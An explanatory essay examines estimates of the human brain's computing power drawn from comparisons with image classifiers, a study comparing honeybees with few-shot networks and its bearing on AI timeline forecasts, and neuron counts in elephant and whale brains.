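In 2017, a machine that ran at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (1 PFLOP/s) cost about $150,000. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler asked whether such a machine already exceeded the capacity of a human brain. For each task, he compared the fraction of the machine that an AI system needs to do the task at human speed with the fraction of the brain's activity that the same task would take. If the first fraction is smaller, the machine has the larger capacity.

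For vision he used Inception, a Google image classifier that performed about as well as people on the 1,000 categories:

- At ten images per second, Inception needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a hundred-thousandth of the machine.
- The visual cortex makes up more than 10% of the brain. If Inception's work corresponds to 1% of the visual cortex, it corresponds to a thousandth of the brain.
- A thousandth is 100 times a hundred-thousandth, so the machine has about 100 times the brain's capacity.

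Put the other way round, the brain's capacity is about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Drexler made the same calculation for speech and translation:

| Task | AI system | Cost at human speed (FLOP/s) | Assumed fraction of the brain | Implied whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images | Inception | 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 10¹³ |
| Transcribing speech | Baidu's Deep Speech 2 | 10⁹ | 0.1% | 10¹² |
| Translating a sentence per second | Google's neural translator | 10¹¹ | 1% | 10¹³ |

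As a check, Drexler used Moravec's retina-based estimate of roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the brain. He thought this estimate was too high, because a working retina is presumably more active than the same volume of typical brain tissue.

Drexler concluded that 1 PFLOP/s machines probably equal or exceed the brain in raw computing capacity, so with suitable software they could do human-level tasks faster than people. The argument doesn't need an accurate estimate of the share of the brain's activity that a task uses. On the Inception figures, the machine falls short only if labelling images takes less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's activity. Drexler thought any value below a thousandth would be hard to defend for the kind of early visual processing that these networks resemble.

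The three comparisons agree to within a factor of ten, but they aren't independent evidence, since each relies on the same kind of guess about the brain. Drexler also didn't adjust for the ways the systems fall short of people. If full human performance at recognising objects took 100 times as much computation as Inception uses, the machine's hundredfold advantage would disappear.

### Carlsmith's wider range

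Carlsmith made a similar comparison a year later that included such an allowance. He used EfficientNet-B2, a classifier with 95% top-five accuracy that needs only about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second. At that rate the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, the same as Inception in Drexler's comparison.

Carlsmith scaled up to the whole brain by number of neurons. A 1995 estimate gives human V1 about 3×10⁸ neurons, but newer counts in chimpanzees made him suspect that this was too low, possibly by a factor of ten. He therefore put V1 at 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. He found no good count for the whole visual cortex, so he roughly estimated its share at 1% to 10%. The 10% figure would be more than half of the cortex's neurons, which seemed high to him.

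That left the task share and the correction factor for the network's shortfall. Carlsmith combined them in three cases:

| Case | Task share | Fraction of the brain's neurons | Shortfall | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3×10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ |

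The tenfold shortfall reflects the size of the input. A typical classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, while the optic nerve has about a million fibres. The hundredfold shortfall is roughly the extra computation needed for BiT-L, a larger classifier that performs better on photographs unlike those it was trained on. Carlsmith wrote that the last factor of ten came more or less "out of thin air".

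The full range, 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, nearly coincides with Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. This agreement means little because the inputs are so uncertain. But an estimate well above 10¹⁷ requires assuming that matching just 1% of V1 takes about a thousand times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 does. Carlsmith thought this assumption was extreme enough to be weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

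The estimates also depend on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates every object in a picture instead of giving the whole picture one label, needs 3×10¹¹ FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from it would raise the estimates by a few orders of magnitude, unless a larger task share offset the increase. However, many of the multiplications in such networks are by zero. The chip maker Cerebras suggests that 50 to 98% of them are wasted, so a count that left them out could be 2 to 50 times lower.

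### How the task share moves the answer

Suppose that matching a person at labelling images takes ten times EfficientNet-B2's 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, that V1 holds 3% of the brain's neurons, and that 1% of V1's activity serves the task. Then 0.03% of the brain does work equivalent to 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and the whole brain comes to about 3×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If only the task share changes, the estimate moves in inverse proportion:

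| Task share of V1 | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3×10¹² |
| 10% | 3×10¹³ |
| 1% | 3×10¹⁴ |
| 0.1% | 3×10¹⁵ |
| 0.01% | 3×10¹⁶ |

Nobody knows which row is right. A researcher could try to measure the share of V1's spikes or energy that goes into recognising objects, but the resources a brain uses for a task can be a poor guide to how much computation the task requires. For example, a person needs many spikes to multiply two long numbers mentally, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Carlsmith thought recognising objects was a fairer test than arithmetic or board games, because brains evolved to spot predators and food.

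His main worry was that the task share may not be a meaningful quantity. He compared estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that even "at least a millionth" makes sense as an answer, and a smaller number wouldn't help. The worry also applies to Drexler's argument, which needed only a loose lower bound on the brain fraction, because even a loose bound is useless if there is no definite quantity to bound.

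Recordings from V1 offer one possible basis for the task share. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from 307 neurons in monkeys. The image accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of these neurons, and in that half it accounted for about 28% on average. A model built on an image classifier could predict about half of this image-driven part. Multiplying a half by 28% by a half gives 7%, which Carlsmith mentions as a rough minimum for how much of V1's activity such networks explain. A task share of 7% would lower the example's estimate to about 5×10¹³ FLOP/s.

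But a network can predict a neuron's activity without performing the same function. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Open Philanthropy that one simple fact about a computer can account for half of the variation in the activity of its transistors. Cadena and colleagues also trained a three-layer network only to predict the recordings, not to label images. It explained 49.8% of the explainable variation, compared with 51.6% for the model based on a classifier. Much of what classifiers capture in V1 is therefore probably general image processing, which any visual task could use.

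### A larger classifier, a larger brain

A forum post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, makes a similar estimate from CoAtNet-7, a classifier with 2.5 billion parameters. It treats the network as equivalent to the whole of V1:

- CoAtNet-7 needs 2.6×10¹² FLOP per image, or 2.6×10¹³ FLOP/s at ten images per second.
- V1 has 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so the brain is about 307 times as large.
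- Multiplying the two gives 8×10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The post scales up training in the same way. CoAtNet-7 took 2×10²³ FLOP to train. Multiplying that by 307 and spreading it over the 18 years it takes a person to grow up gives about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The post reports 5×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about half the rate calculated from its own inputs.

Its author came to doubt the estimate after collecting most of the data. The estimate had assumed that an existing program already does what one brain region does. CoAtNet-7 labels still images of 512 by 512 pixels, or about a quarter of a million pixels each, while the eye has 120 million rods. The visual system also assembles a scene from the blurred fragments it receives as the eyes jump about, builds something like a three-dimensional model, and follows what happens over time. The author suspected that some of this happens outside V1, but still concluded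 that the assumption had failed.

The objection about resolution is weaker than it looks, because the rods' signals reach V1 through only about a million fibres per eye, and CoAtNet-7's input has nearly 800,000 numbers, counting three colour values per pixel. The other objections are sound, so the task share is well below the 100% assumed in the post. A share of 10% would raise the estimate to 8×10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

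The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of program. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2, though both label photographs. If CoAtNet-7 replaced Inception in Drexler's comparison and everything else stayed the same, the estimate for the brain would be 2.6×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 26 times the capacity of his 1 PFLOP/s machine. Drexler could reply that the extra computation isn't necessary, because a network using much less computation already matched people on ImageNet. That reply is fair if ImageNet accuracy is the right standard for matching people.

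### What else the visual cortex does

The functional method fits best with an older view of the brain in which each region has one simple job, such as detecting edges in V1. Several of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted thought this view was wrong. In one study, mice viewed ImageNet pictures while moving freely, and the same V1 neurons responded to both the pictures and the movements. In another, mice ran down a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places. A purely visual neuron should respond equally to both, but the responses in V1 changed with where the mouse thought it was.

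V1 also fills in what the eye doesn't receive. A pattern shown first at one angle and then at another can seem to rotate. Brain scans of people watching such a pattern show V1 representing the angle in between, which never appeared on the screen. Simple classifiers don't fill in missing input this way. Neurons in the visual cortex also keep learning, while a typical classifier's connections stay fixed after training.

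Kate Storrs, a neuroscientist who spoke to Open Philanthropy, thought that naming the main object in a picture was a tiny portion of what the visual system can do. In her view, the core of vision is understanding the world as a three-dimensional space of objects that one can move through. It is also unclear where recognition stops and thought begins. Carlsmith gives the examples of recognising a house and recognising a house one would like to live in.

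All of this lowers the task share and raises the estimate, but by an unknown amount. The different functions may share much of their early processing, since an animal needs to detect edges and surfaces both to recognise a rock and to climb over it. If so, labelling images could use a sizeable part of V1 even though it is only one of V1's many functions.

### Do larger networks predict the cortex better?

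If classifiers grew steadily more like the visual cortex as they grew larger and more accurate, researchers could estimate the cortex's computing power from that of the most brainlike network. For some years this approach looked promising. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues used a network trained to recognise objects to predict about half of the explainable variation in neural responses in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing. More accurate classifiers tended to predict these responses better.

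That trend has since stopped or reversed. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found that predictions of IT improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and then got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that labels images better than people do, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019. The more accurate networks also relied on parts of the picture that people don't consider important, such as background textures and printed labels.

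Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. The networks' match to neural activity levelled off near 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 as training compute increased, and the match to V1 improved least. Their match to behaviour, measured by which objects the networks and primates confuse, kept improving, but very slowly. On the fitted curve, halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much training compute.

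By contrast, a study from Meta found that larger networks matched brain activity better. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) compared networks of the same design but different sizes with scans of people looking at photographs. Going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average correlation with brain activity from 0.096 to 0.107. The gain was statistically reliable but small for a fiftyfold increase in size, and it came mostly from higher regions such as the prefrontal cortex, not from V1.

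Studies from 2026 mostly find that larger models match brain activity little or no better than smaller ones. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), the small, medium and large versions of one network explained 22%, 23% and 22% of the variation in the activity of a body-selective region of human visual cortex. *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?* (2026) compared 32 models with electrical recordings from the scalp and found that design mattered much more than size. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) reports that the match between models and brain scans changes with model size, but that a control score, which measures how much similarity would arise without a real match, changes almost identically. It attributes the apparent gain to both signals varying smoothly over time.

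High scores may also be too easy to achieve. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested 47 models on brain scans of people watching short videos. Very different models scored about the same, and on one common measure the best of them predicted a person's brain activity as well as other people's brain activity did. But each visual region also has a characteristic pattern of similarity to the other regions. This pattern is stable from person to person, and even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it.

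The functional method doesn't need a program to work the way the brain does, so none of this refutes it. But the size of the best-matching network is a poor guide to how much computation the cortex does. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of this. It describes a 60-million-parameter model of neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area in monkeys, and compact models that were about as accurate with 5,000 times fewer parameters, or roughly 12,000. Strong compression also worked for V1 and IT. The result doesn't give a new brain estimate, because a parameter count isn't a FLOP count and modelling a whole region would take many of these compact models. But it supports Carlsmith's suspicion that the large networks used to predict neurons do more computation than the task requires.

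### How close machine vision is to human vision

The shortfall depends on what counts as human level. For the original ImageNet test, the human benchmark comes largely from one person, who labelled 1,500 photographs and included the right answer in five guesses about 95% of the time. The test is hard for people in some ways, since it requires telling apart many breeds of dog, but it is also narrow. People can probably recognise more than 10,000 kinds of object, and they know about 5,000 faces on average. In 2019, classifiers' accuracy dropped by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove regularities that help classifiers recognise objects in ordinary pictures.

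The gap between people and neural networks in labelling images has largely closed. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture and whose human benchmark comes from five people. Of these networks, 111 were at human level and four were above it. *LAION-C* (2025) tested people and networks on heavily distorted pictures, a task at which people had been far ahead only a few years earlier. The best networks now match or outperform people, even on artificial distortions that were probably not in their training data.

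People still do much better on broader visual tasks than even multimodal models, which are large language models that also take in images. Early in 2026, *BabyVision* and *KidVis* both found large gaps between these models and people on basic tasks that young children can do, such as tracking a line or telling similar shapes apart. Newer models have improved, but the gap remains. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, such as how many eggs some trays can hold. The best of the eight models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three attempts, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. These scores understate how well the models see in general, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already found easy.

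In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested people and AI models on things that people infer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two others or why someone has stopped running for a bus. People got 93.1% right and GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, so progress is fast. Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 25 models by cause. The model had misjudged something visible in the picture, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, in 53% of them, and had used faulty logic in 5%.

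Given these results, anyone using the method still has to guess either the task share or the shortfall, depending on what the comparison covers. The best networks match people at labelling photographs, so the shortfall can be close to 1 if the comparison covers only that, but the task share is still a guess. If the comparison covers everything people do with their eyes, the task share approaches 100%, but the shortfall has to be guessed because no program yet does the whole job. A model that matched people across tests like these would make both guesses much easier, since dividing its running compute by the visual cortex's fraction of the brain would give a whole-brain estimate. That estimate would probably be too high, because multimodal models use part of their compute for tasks unrelated to sight, such as writing essays and computer code.

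## Honeybees and image classification from few examples

A honeybee is a simpler test case than the human visual cortex. Its brain has about a million neurons, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as a person's, and a single graphics processor has more computing power than most estimates for the bee's brain. If a brain's computing power predicts what it can do, a neural network that uses about as much computing power as a bee's brain should see about as well as a bee.

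Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this comparison in a 2020 draft report that forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She argued that running such a system would take roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. She supported this by claiming that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computing power. During an internship at Open Philanthropy, Eleni Shor tested this claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021).

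Shor compared bees and networks at few-shot image classification, which means sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. In a "five-way one-shot" test, the learner sees one example from each of five categories and then places a new picture in one of them. The test was relevant to Cotra's forecast because a system that learns new tasks from few examples could in principle learn economically important ones. Shor admitted that this argument was not very strong, and she chose the task mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and machines on this kind of task.

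### Matching pictures in a maze

The bee results came from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues at the Australian National University published in 2004. Their bees flew through a maze with three chambers:

- The back wall of the first chamber carried a sample picture, with a hole in the middle that led to the second chamber.
- In the second chamber, the bee could look through a transparent sheet at four more pictures on the far wall of the third.
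- The bee then flew through a hole in the sheet and landed on a tube in the middle of one of the four pictures. Only the tube in the correct picture led to sugar solution.

The four pictures always showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. During training, one of them was identical to the sample, and the bee had to find it. The researchers changed the sample and shuffled the four pictures every ten minutes, so a bee couldn't succeed by remembering where the sugar had been. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose the identical picture 60% of the time, versus 25% for random guessing. They matched pictures they had never seen before equally well, at 61 to 62%.

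In the hardest test, a bee that had just passed one star-shaped flower had to choose a different star-shaped flower, sometimes in another colour, with no identical picture available. Nobody had trained the bees to match by category, but they still chose correctly about 60% of the time. Control tests showed that they weren't following the smell of the sugar. In a separate maze with two choices, bees learned to tell apart two pictures from the same category, scoring 63 to 78% against 50% for guessing, so they weren't simply failing to notice differences within a category.

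All the landscapes Zhang and colleagues used had blue sky above green or brown ground, with a horizon between them, and all the round flowers were roughly symmetrical about their centres. A bee could do well by combining a few such features, and the researchers didn't conclude that bees have a concept of a landscape.

### How much of each picture a bee sees

A bee's compound eye consists of thousands of facets, each of which samples the light from one direction, much like a large pixel. Shor estimated that each eye has a resolution of about 100 by 100 pixels. She also estimated, from a diagram of the maze, that each picture spanned about 20 of those pixels in each direction when viewed from the second chamber. The effective resolution was therefore about 20 by 20, or 400 pixels, which is 4% of the eye's total.

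Measurements of the bee's eye make this plausible, although they have disagreed for almost a century. According to *A new, fluorescence-based method for visualizing the pseudopupil and assessing optical acuity*, anatomical work from 1928 implies an angle of about 1.6 degrees between neighbouring facets in the sharpest part of the eye. At that spacing, 20 facets cover about 33 degrees. The pictures were 18 centimetres across and would cover the same angle from about 30 centimetres away. From half that distance, they would cover nearly twice as many facets in each direction. The 20-by-20 figure therefore holds only if the bees decided in the second chamber, as Shor assumed, rather than while approaching the pictures.

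Shor thought this coarse view limited the bees' accuracy more than their ability to learn did. Her evidence was that they were no better at finding an identical picture than at finding another member of the same category. If generalising had been the hard part, they should have done worse at the second task.

The scores of individual bees suggest that resolution can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues published separate results for two bees in the category test with new pictures. One chose correctly on 26 of 34 visits (76%) and the other on 29 of 34 (85%). These bees probably didn't have much sharper eyes than the rest, so the pictures must have contained enough visible detail for a score well above 60%. The best neural networks also did well at low resolution, scoring about 90% by 2021 on few-shot tests with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which is only slightly sharper. A bee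 that hadn't fully learned the matching rule, or that sometimes explored other tubes, would also score about equally badly on both kinds of test.

A fixed pixel count can also understate how much detail a bee sees in moving objects. In *Effects of object motion on visual acuity in honeybees*, Desai, Garratt and colleagues (2026) trained bees to visit a diamond-shaped artificial flower, then let them choose between a diamond and a disc. When both shapes were still, the bees preferred the diamond at 1.9 degrees across or larger, but showed no reliable preference at 0.88 degrees or below. When both shapes swung from side to side, 72% of the bees chose the diamond even at 0.44 degrees.

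That is smaller than the limit of about 0.6 degrees that Rigosi et al. (2017), in *Visual acuity of the honey bee retina*, inferred from recordings of single photoreceptors. Desai and colleagues suggest that movement may turn fine spatial detail into rapid changes over time, which later stages of the visual system could combine. This probably doesn't raise the effective resolution in Zhang's maze by much, because the pictures there were still, and the bees in Desai's experiment got no help from their own flight when they looked at small still shapes.

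### A thousandfold gap

For the machine side of the comparison, Shor chose CIFAR-FS because its pictures are about as coarse as those the bees saw. This few-shot test uses 32-by-32-pixel photographs from 100 categories. Its standard version has five options, while the bees had four. Using a simple model of how accuracy falls as options are added, Shor estimated that 60% accuracy with four options corresponds to about 55% with five.

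She then looked through a public ranking of networks and picked the one closest to the bees, which scored 72.8%. It came from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). In this system, a convolutional network called ResNet-12 turns each picture into a long list of numbers that describe its features, and a much simpler classifier uses those numbers to separate the categories. Only the classifier has to learn each new task, because the network has already been trained to produce features that work well on unfamiliar categories.

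Lee and colleagues did not say how much computation the network needs per picture, so Shor estimated it from ResNet-18, a related network that needs about 5×10⁸ FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Scaling this down in proportion to the number of layers and pixels gave about 2×10⁷ FLOP per picture.

For the bee, she used the mechanistic method, with Carlsmith's assumptions about human neurons:

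- A bee's brain has about a billion synapses. At 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike, they need 3×10⁹ FLOP/s.
- Its million neurons need 10⁴ FLOP/s each to compute when to fire, which adds 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
- The total is 1.3×10¹⁰ FLOP/s. About a third of the neurons are in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures involved in learning, so Shor counted a third of the total, or about 4×10⁹ FLOP/s.
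- If the bee takes five seconds to classify a picture, it uses 2×10¹⁰ FLOP.

By this estimate, the bee uses 1,000 times as much computation as the network, and the network is more accurate.

Shor's figure of five seconds per decision is a somewhat arbitrary guess. Each test in Zhang's experiment lasted ten minutes, and about ten bees made two visits each, so a new visit began about every 30 seconds. Shor reasoned that the decision must take less time than that. If it takes half a second, the bee uses 2×10⁹ FLOP and the ratio falls to 100.

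A later study, *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* (MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues, 2023), suggests that bees sometimes choose between coloured discs quickly. The researchers filmed 20 bees and grouped the times they spent inspecting a disc into half-second steps. Telling colours apart is easier than matching photographs, so these times can't simply replace Shor's guess. But the bees' quick acceptances were more often correct than their slow ones. Multiplying brain power by time therefore counts a bee's hesitation as necessary work, when the bee may just be unsure.

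The estimate of the bee brain's computing power is even less certain than the time. Carlsmith's ranges for neurons and synapses put a bee's whole brain between about 2×10⁸ and 10¹² FLOP/s, a factor of about 5,000. Shor also assumed that bee neurons work like human ones, but small animals tend to see faster changes than large ones, which suggests that bee neurons may fire more often. Her figure covers only the mushroom bodies and leaves out the optic lobes, which process signals from the eyes first. Including the rest of the brain could at most triple it.

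### Recounting the network's operations

Shor noted that counting operations directly from the network's design would be more accurate than scaling down from ResNet-18, but she didn't know how to do it. Lee and colleagues describe the network in enough detail to do the count. ResNet-12 has four blocks of three layers each, and the picture shrinks from 32 by 32 to 4 by 4 positions across them. Multiplying the number of positions by the size and number of the filters gives about 77, 142, 147 and 147 million multiplications for the four blocks. With a similar number of additions, the total is about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, 50 times Shor's estimate.

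Her scaling went wrong mainly because the standard ResNet-18 shrinks a picture to a sixteenth as many positions before most of its layers process it, while ResNet-12 starts at full resolution. ResNet-12 also has wider layers. *Matching Feature Sets for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2022) lists 12.4 million parameters for ResNet-12 and 11.5 million for ResNet-18, so ResNet-12 is larger despite having fewer layers. With the corrected count, the bee uses only about 20 times as much computation as the network, or twice as much as the network if the bee decides in half a second.

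But ResNet-12 is also much more accurate than the bees, and smaller networks come closer to their level. Lee and colleagues list a simple four-layer network that scores 55.5%, almost exactly Shor's estimate for the bees. Counted the same way, it needs about 3×10⁷ FLOP per picture.

Newer designs have also made high accuracy cheaper. Malo, Falcão and Najman (2026), in *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification*, tested a network that examines each picture through seven parallel sets of filters of different sizes. It scored 71.9%, and a version with sparser filters scored 71.3% with less than half the computation. Their operation counts appear to treat a multiplication and an addition as one operation, so the table doubles them:

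| Network | Five-way one-shot accuracy | FLOP per picture | Bee ÷ network, 5 seconds | Bee ÷ network, 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12, Shor's estimate | 72.8% | 2×10⁷ | 1,000 | 100 |
| ResNet-12, direct count | 72.8% | 10⁹ | 20 | 2 |
| Malo and colleagues, standard version | 71.9% | 3×10⁸ | 70 | 7 |
| Malo and colleagues, sparser version | 71.3% | 1.1×10⁸ | 180 | 18 |
| Simple four-layer network | 55.5% | 3×10⁷ | 700 | 70 |

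Shor's thousandfold gap is therefore roughly right for a network about as accurate as a bee, but far too large for the network she chose. Even the ratio of 700 overstates the network's advantage, because it compares everything the bee does in one trial with the computation needed to process one picture. A bee in the maze looks at five pictures, the sample and the four options. A network doing the same task would have to process all five, which would divide every ratio in the table by five.

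It is also unclear whether the two tests are equally hard. Shor thought the bees' pictures were somewhat harder to classify because the two kinds of flower looked so similar. But the landscapes were easy to recognise by their horizon and were a little darker than the other pictures. Running a network on the bees' pictures at 20 by 20 pixels would settle much of this, but nobody seems to have done it.

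### From bees to a forecast

Shor described her extrapolation from the bee result to a forecast as naive. If bees use 1,000 times as much computation as a network that does the same task, then a machine might match a human brain with a thousandth of the brain's computing power. Dividing Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain by 1,000 would give 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for transformative AI. Cotra's earlier central estimate was 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

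Shor put the lower figure into Cotra's forecasting model and left everything else unchanged. This moved the median date for transformative AI, the year by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived, from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor advised readers to move the date only to about 2045, because her comparison was so uncertain.

She also considered the result mild support for Cotra's approach. A thousandfold gap is large, but it is comparable to the uncertainty in the estimates of brain compute, and a much larger gap would have made it hard to trust any comparison between brains and machines. The support is weak because the bee's computing power alone is uncertain by a factor of several thousand, so only an enormous gap could have counted against the approach.

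Rohin Shah, who reviewed Shor's study for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the comparison favoured the machine. One would expect a network trained for a single task to be more efficient at it than an animal that evolved to do many. He gave three examples of how this could matter:

- Bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge distance, while the network only needs features that help it classify pictures.
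- Bees can probably classify a wider variety of images. The network might fail on stylised drawings, for example.
- A bee may recognise the right picture and still go somewhere else. It could classify with 90% accuracy and land on the correct tube only 60% of the time.

Shah guessed that these biases were worth a factor of about 50, which would mean that transformative AI needs about a twentieth of the human brain's computing power instead of a thousandth. He called this a wild guess, and it still led him to a date of around 2045. He accepted that transformative AI could also be narrower than a person, so part of the machine's advantage might carry over, but he expected it to need a fairly broad understanding of the world, which would make the advantage much smaller than that of an image classifier over a bee. His factor of 20 is unrelated to the identical corrected ratio for ResNet-12, because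 he was adjusting for the bee's other abilities, which the corrected ratio leaves out.

The second example is open to dispute. Shor pointed to a 1996 experiment in which bees sorted abstract shapes by symmetry with about 85% accuracy, which suggests they might cope with stylised images. Another commenter remembered bees being surprisingly narrow and bad at abstract shapes.

A bee's choice reflects what it expects to gain or lose as well as what it sees, whereas a network in a test simply outputs its best guess. Hernández, García and colleagues (2025), in *Honey Bee Foraging Decisions Are Shaped by Floral Trait Distinctiveness*, found that bees' accuracy in choosing the correct flower colour depended partly on whether nectar production was increasing or decreasing. MaBouDi and colleagues found that bees rejected flowers readily and accepted them only on stronger evidence, perhaps because predators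 lie in wait on flowers.

Shah's first example again raises the problem of the task share. Carlsmith considered shares of roughly 0.3% to 10% for the human visual cortex. If the same range applied to the mushroom bodies, the ratio of 700 for the simple four-layer network would fall to between 2 and 70. If the bee also decided in half a second, the ratio would fall to between 0.2 and 7. The bee might then be more efficient than the network, so the comparison doesn't establish which needs less computation for the task.

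### Training and examples

Shor compared only the computation needed to run the two systems. One reader objected that most of the computation goes into training, and suspected that a fair figure for the machine would be closer to the bee's.

A rough calculation supports this. The version of Lee and colleagues' network that scored 72.8% trained for 21 rounds of 1,000 practice tasks, with 55 pictures in each task, so it processed a picture about 1.2 million times. Learning from a picture takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, which gives a total of about 3.5×10¹⁵ FLOP. The total was about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP if each round instead contained 1,000 batches of eight tasks; the description is unclear on this point. At Shor's estimate of 1.3×10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a bee's whole brain would take between 3 and 25 days to do that much computation, a range that includes the 11 days Zhang's experiment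 lasted.

Once training is included, the machine has no clear advantage at this one task. The comparison shifts in the network's favour if it goes on to classify billions of pictures, because it needs to train only once and engineers can copy it freely, while every bee has to learn for itself. Training can also improve a network without increasing the computation it needs to run. Malo and colleagues' version of the simple network scored 56.7% after practising on five-way tasks and 64.2% after practising on 20-way tasks.

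Bees also seem to need far fewer examples. The 72.8% network trained on 48,000 photographs from 80 categories. Zhang's bees trained on four pictures, shown repeatedly, and then matched new pictures by category without any training in categories. Shor found this more impressive than anything the networks did.

However, the bees had spent their lives finding flowers, and evolution had shaped their brains for that work over millions of years. Zhang and colleagues couldn't say whether the four categories were innate or learned. Nobody can control everything a bee has seen, as engineers can for a network, so comparing the numbers of training pictures exaggerates the difference by an unknown amount. Shor suggested that what a bee learns during its life may be more like the way GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt than like training a network.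 In that case, it would be fairer to compare the network's training with the bee's evolution, and nobody has a good estimate of how much computation that took.

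## Elephants, eagles and flies: do sharper senses or bigger brains mean more intelligence?

Large animals cast doubt on the assumption, made in comparing bees with networks, that a brain's computing power is a rough guide to what the animal can do. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and a minke whale's nearly twice as much, yet neither animal has a person's range of abilities. If most of an elephant's brain does something other than thinking, much of a human brain may too. A machine could then reach general intelligence with less computing power than a whole human brain.

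An argument posted on an internet forum in 2021 proposed that the extra tissue processes sensory input. It works by elimination:

- Mammals with larger bodies have larger brains, but their intelligence seems to depend on how far the brain exceeds the size expected for the body. A blue whale's brain is huge but not large for such a body, so most of it must be there for some other reason.
- Moving heavier muscles doesn't take a larger brain. The brain only sends the signal, and it makes a muscle pull harder by sending pulses more often, not by sending stronger ones.
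- Fine control of movement can't be the reason, because a whale barely has limbs. Protection against injury can't be either, because a thicker skull would be cheaper.
- A larger animal can collect more sensory data, however, and processing images takes machines a lot of computing power.

The author concluded that a brain might be able to trade some sensory sharpness for more general cognitive ability. One reader inferred that AI should need much less than a brain's worth of processing to match human intelligence, especially in programs that handle only text. Another suggested that big brains are for solving hard problems rather than handling large inputs, since an animal looking for something simple can process a lot of sensory data with little computation. That reader admitted that the idea was hard to test, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to survive in a given environment.

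### Where the elephant keeps its neurons

The argument's main example was the African elephant, which has an exceptionally keen sense of smell and a very large cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The author had misread "cerebrum" and placed the brain's smell area, the piriform cortex, in the cerebellum. It is part of the cerebral cortex, and the author added a correction after a reader pointed out the mistake.

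The cerebellum does hold nearly all of the elephant's neurons, though. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, examined half the brain of one adult male. They ground it up piece by piece into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counted samples under a microscope and doubled the result. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, did the same for one whale:

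| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | In the cerebellum | In the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 69 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 54 billion | 3.2 billion |

Mammals typically have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. The elephant has 45 and the whale 17.

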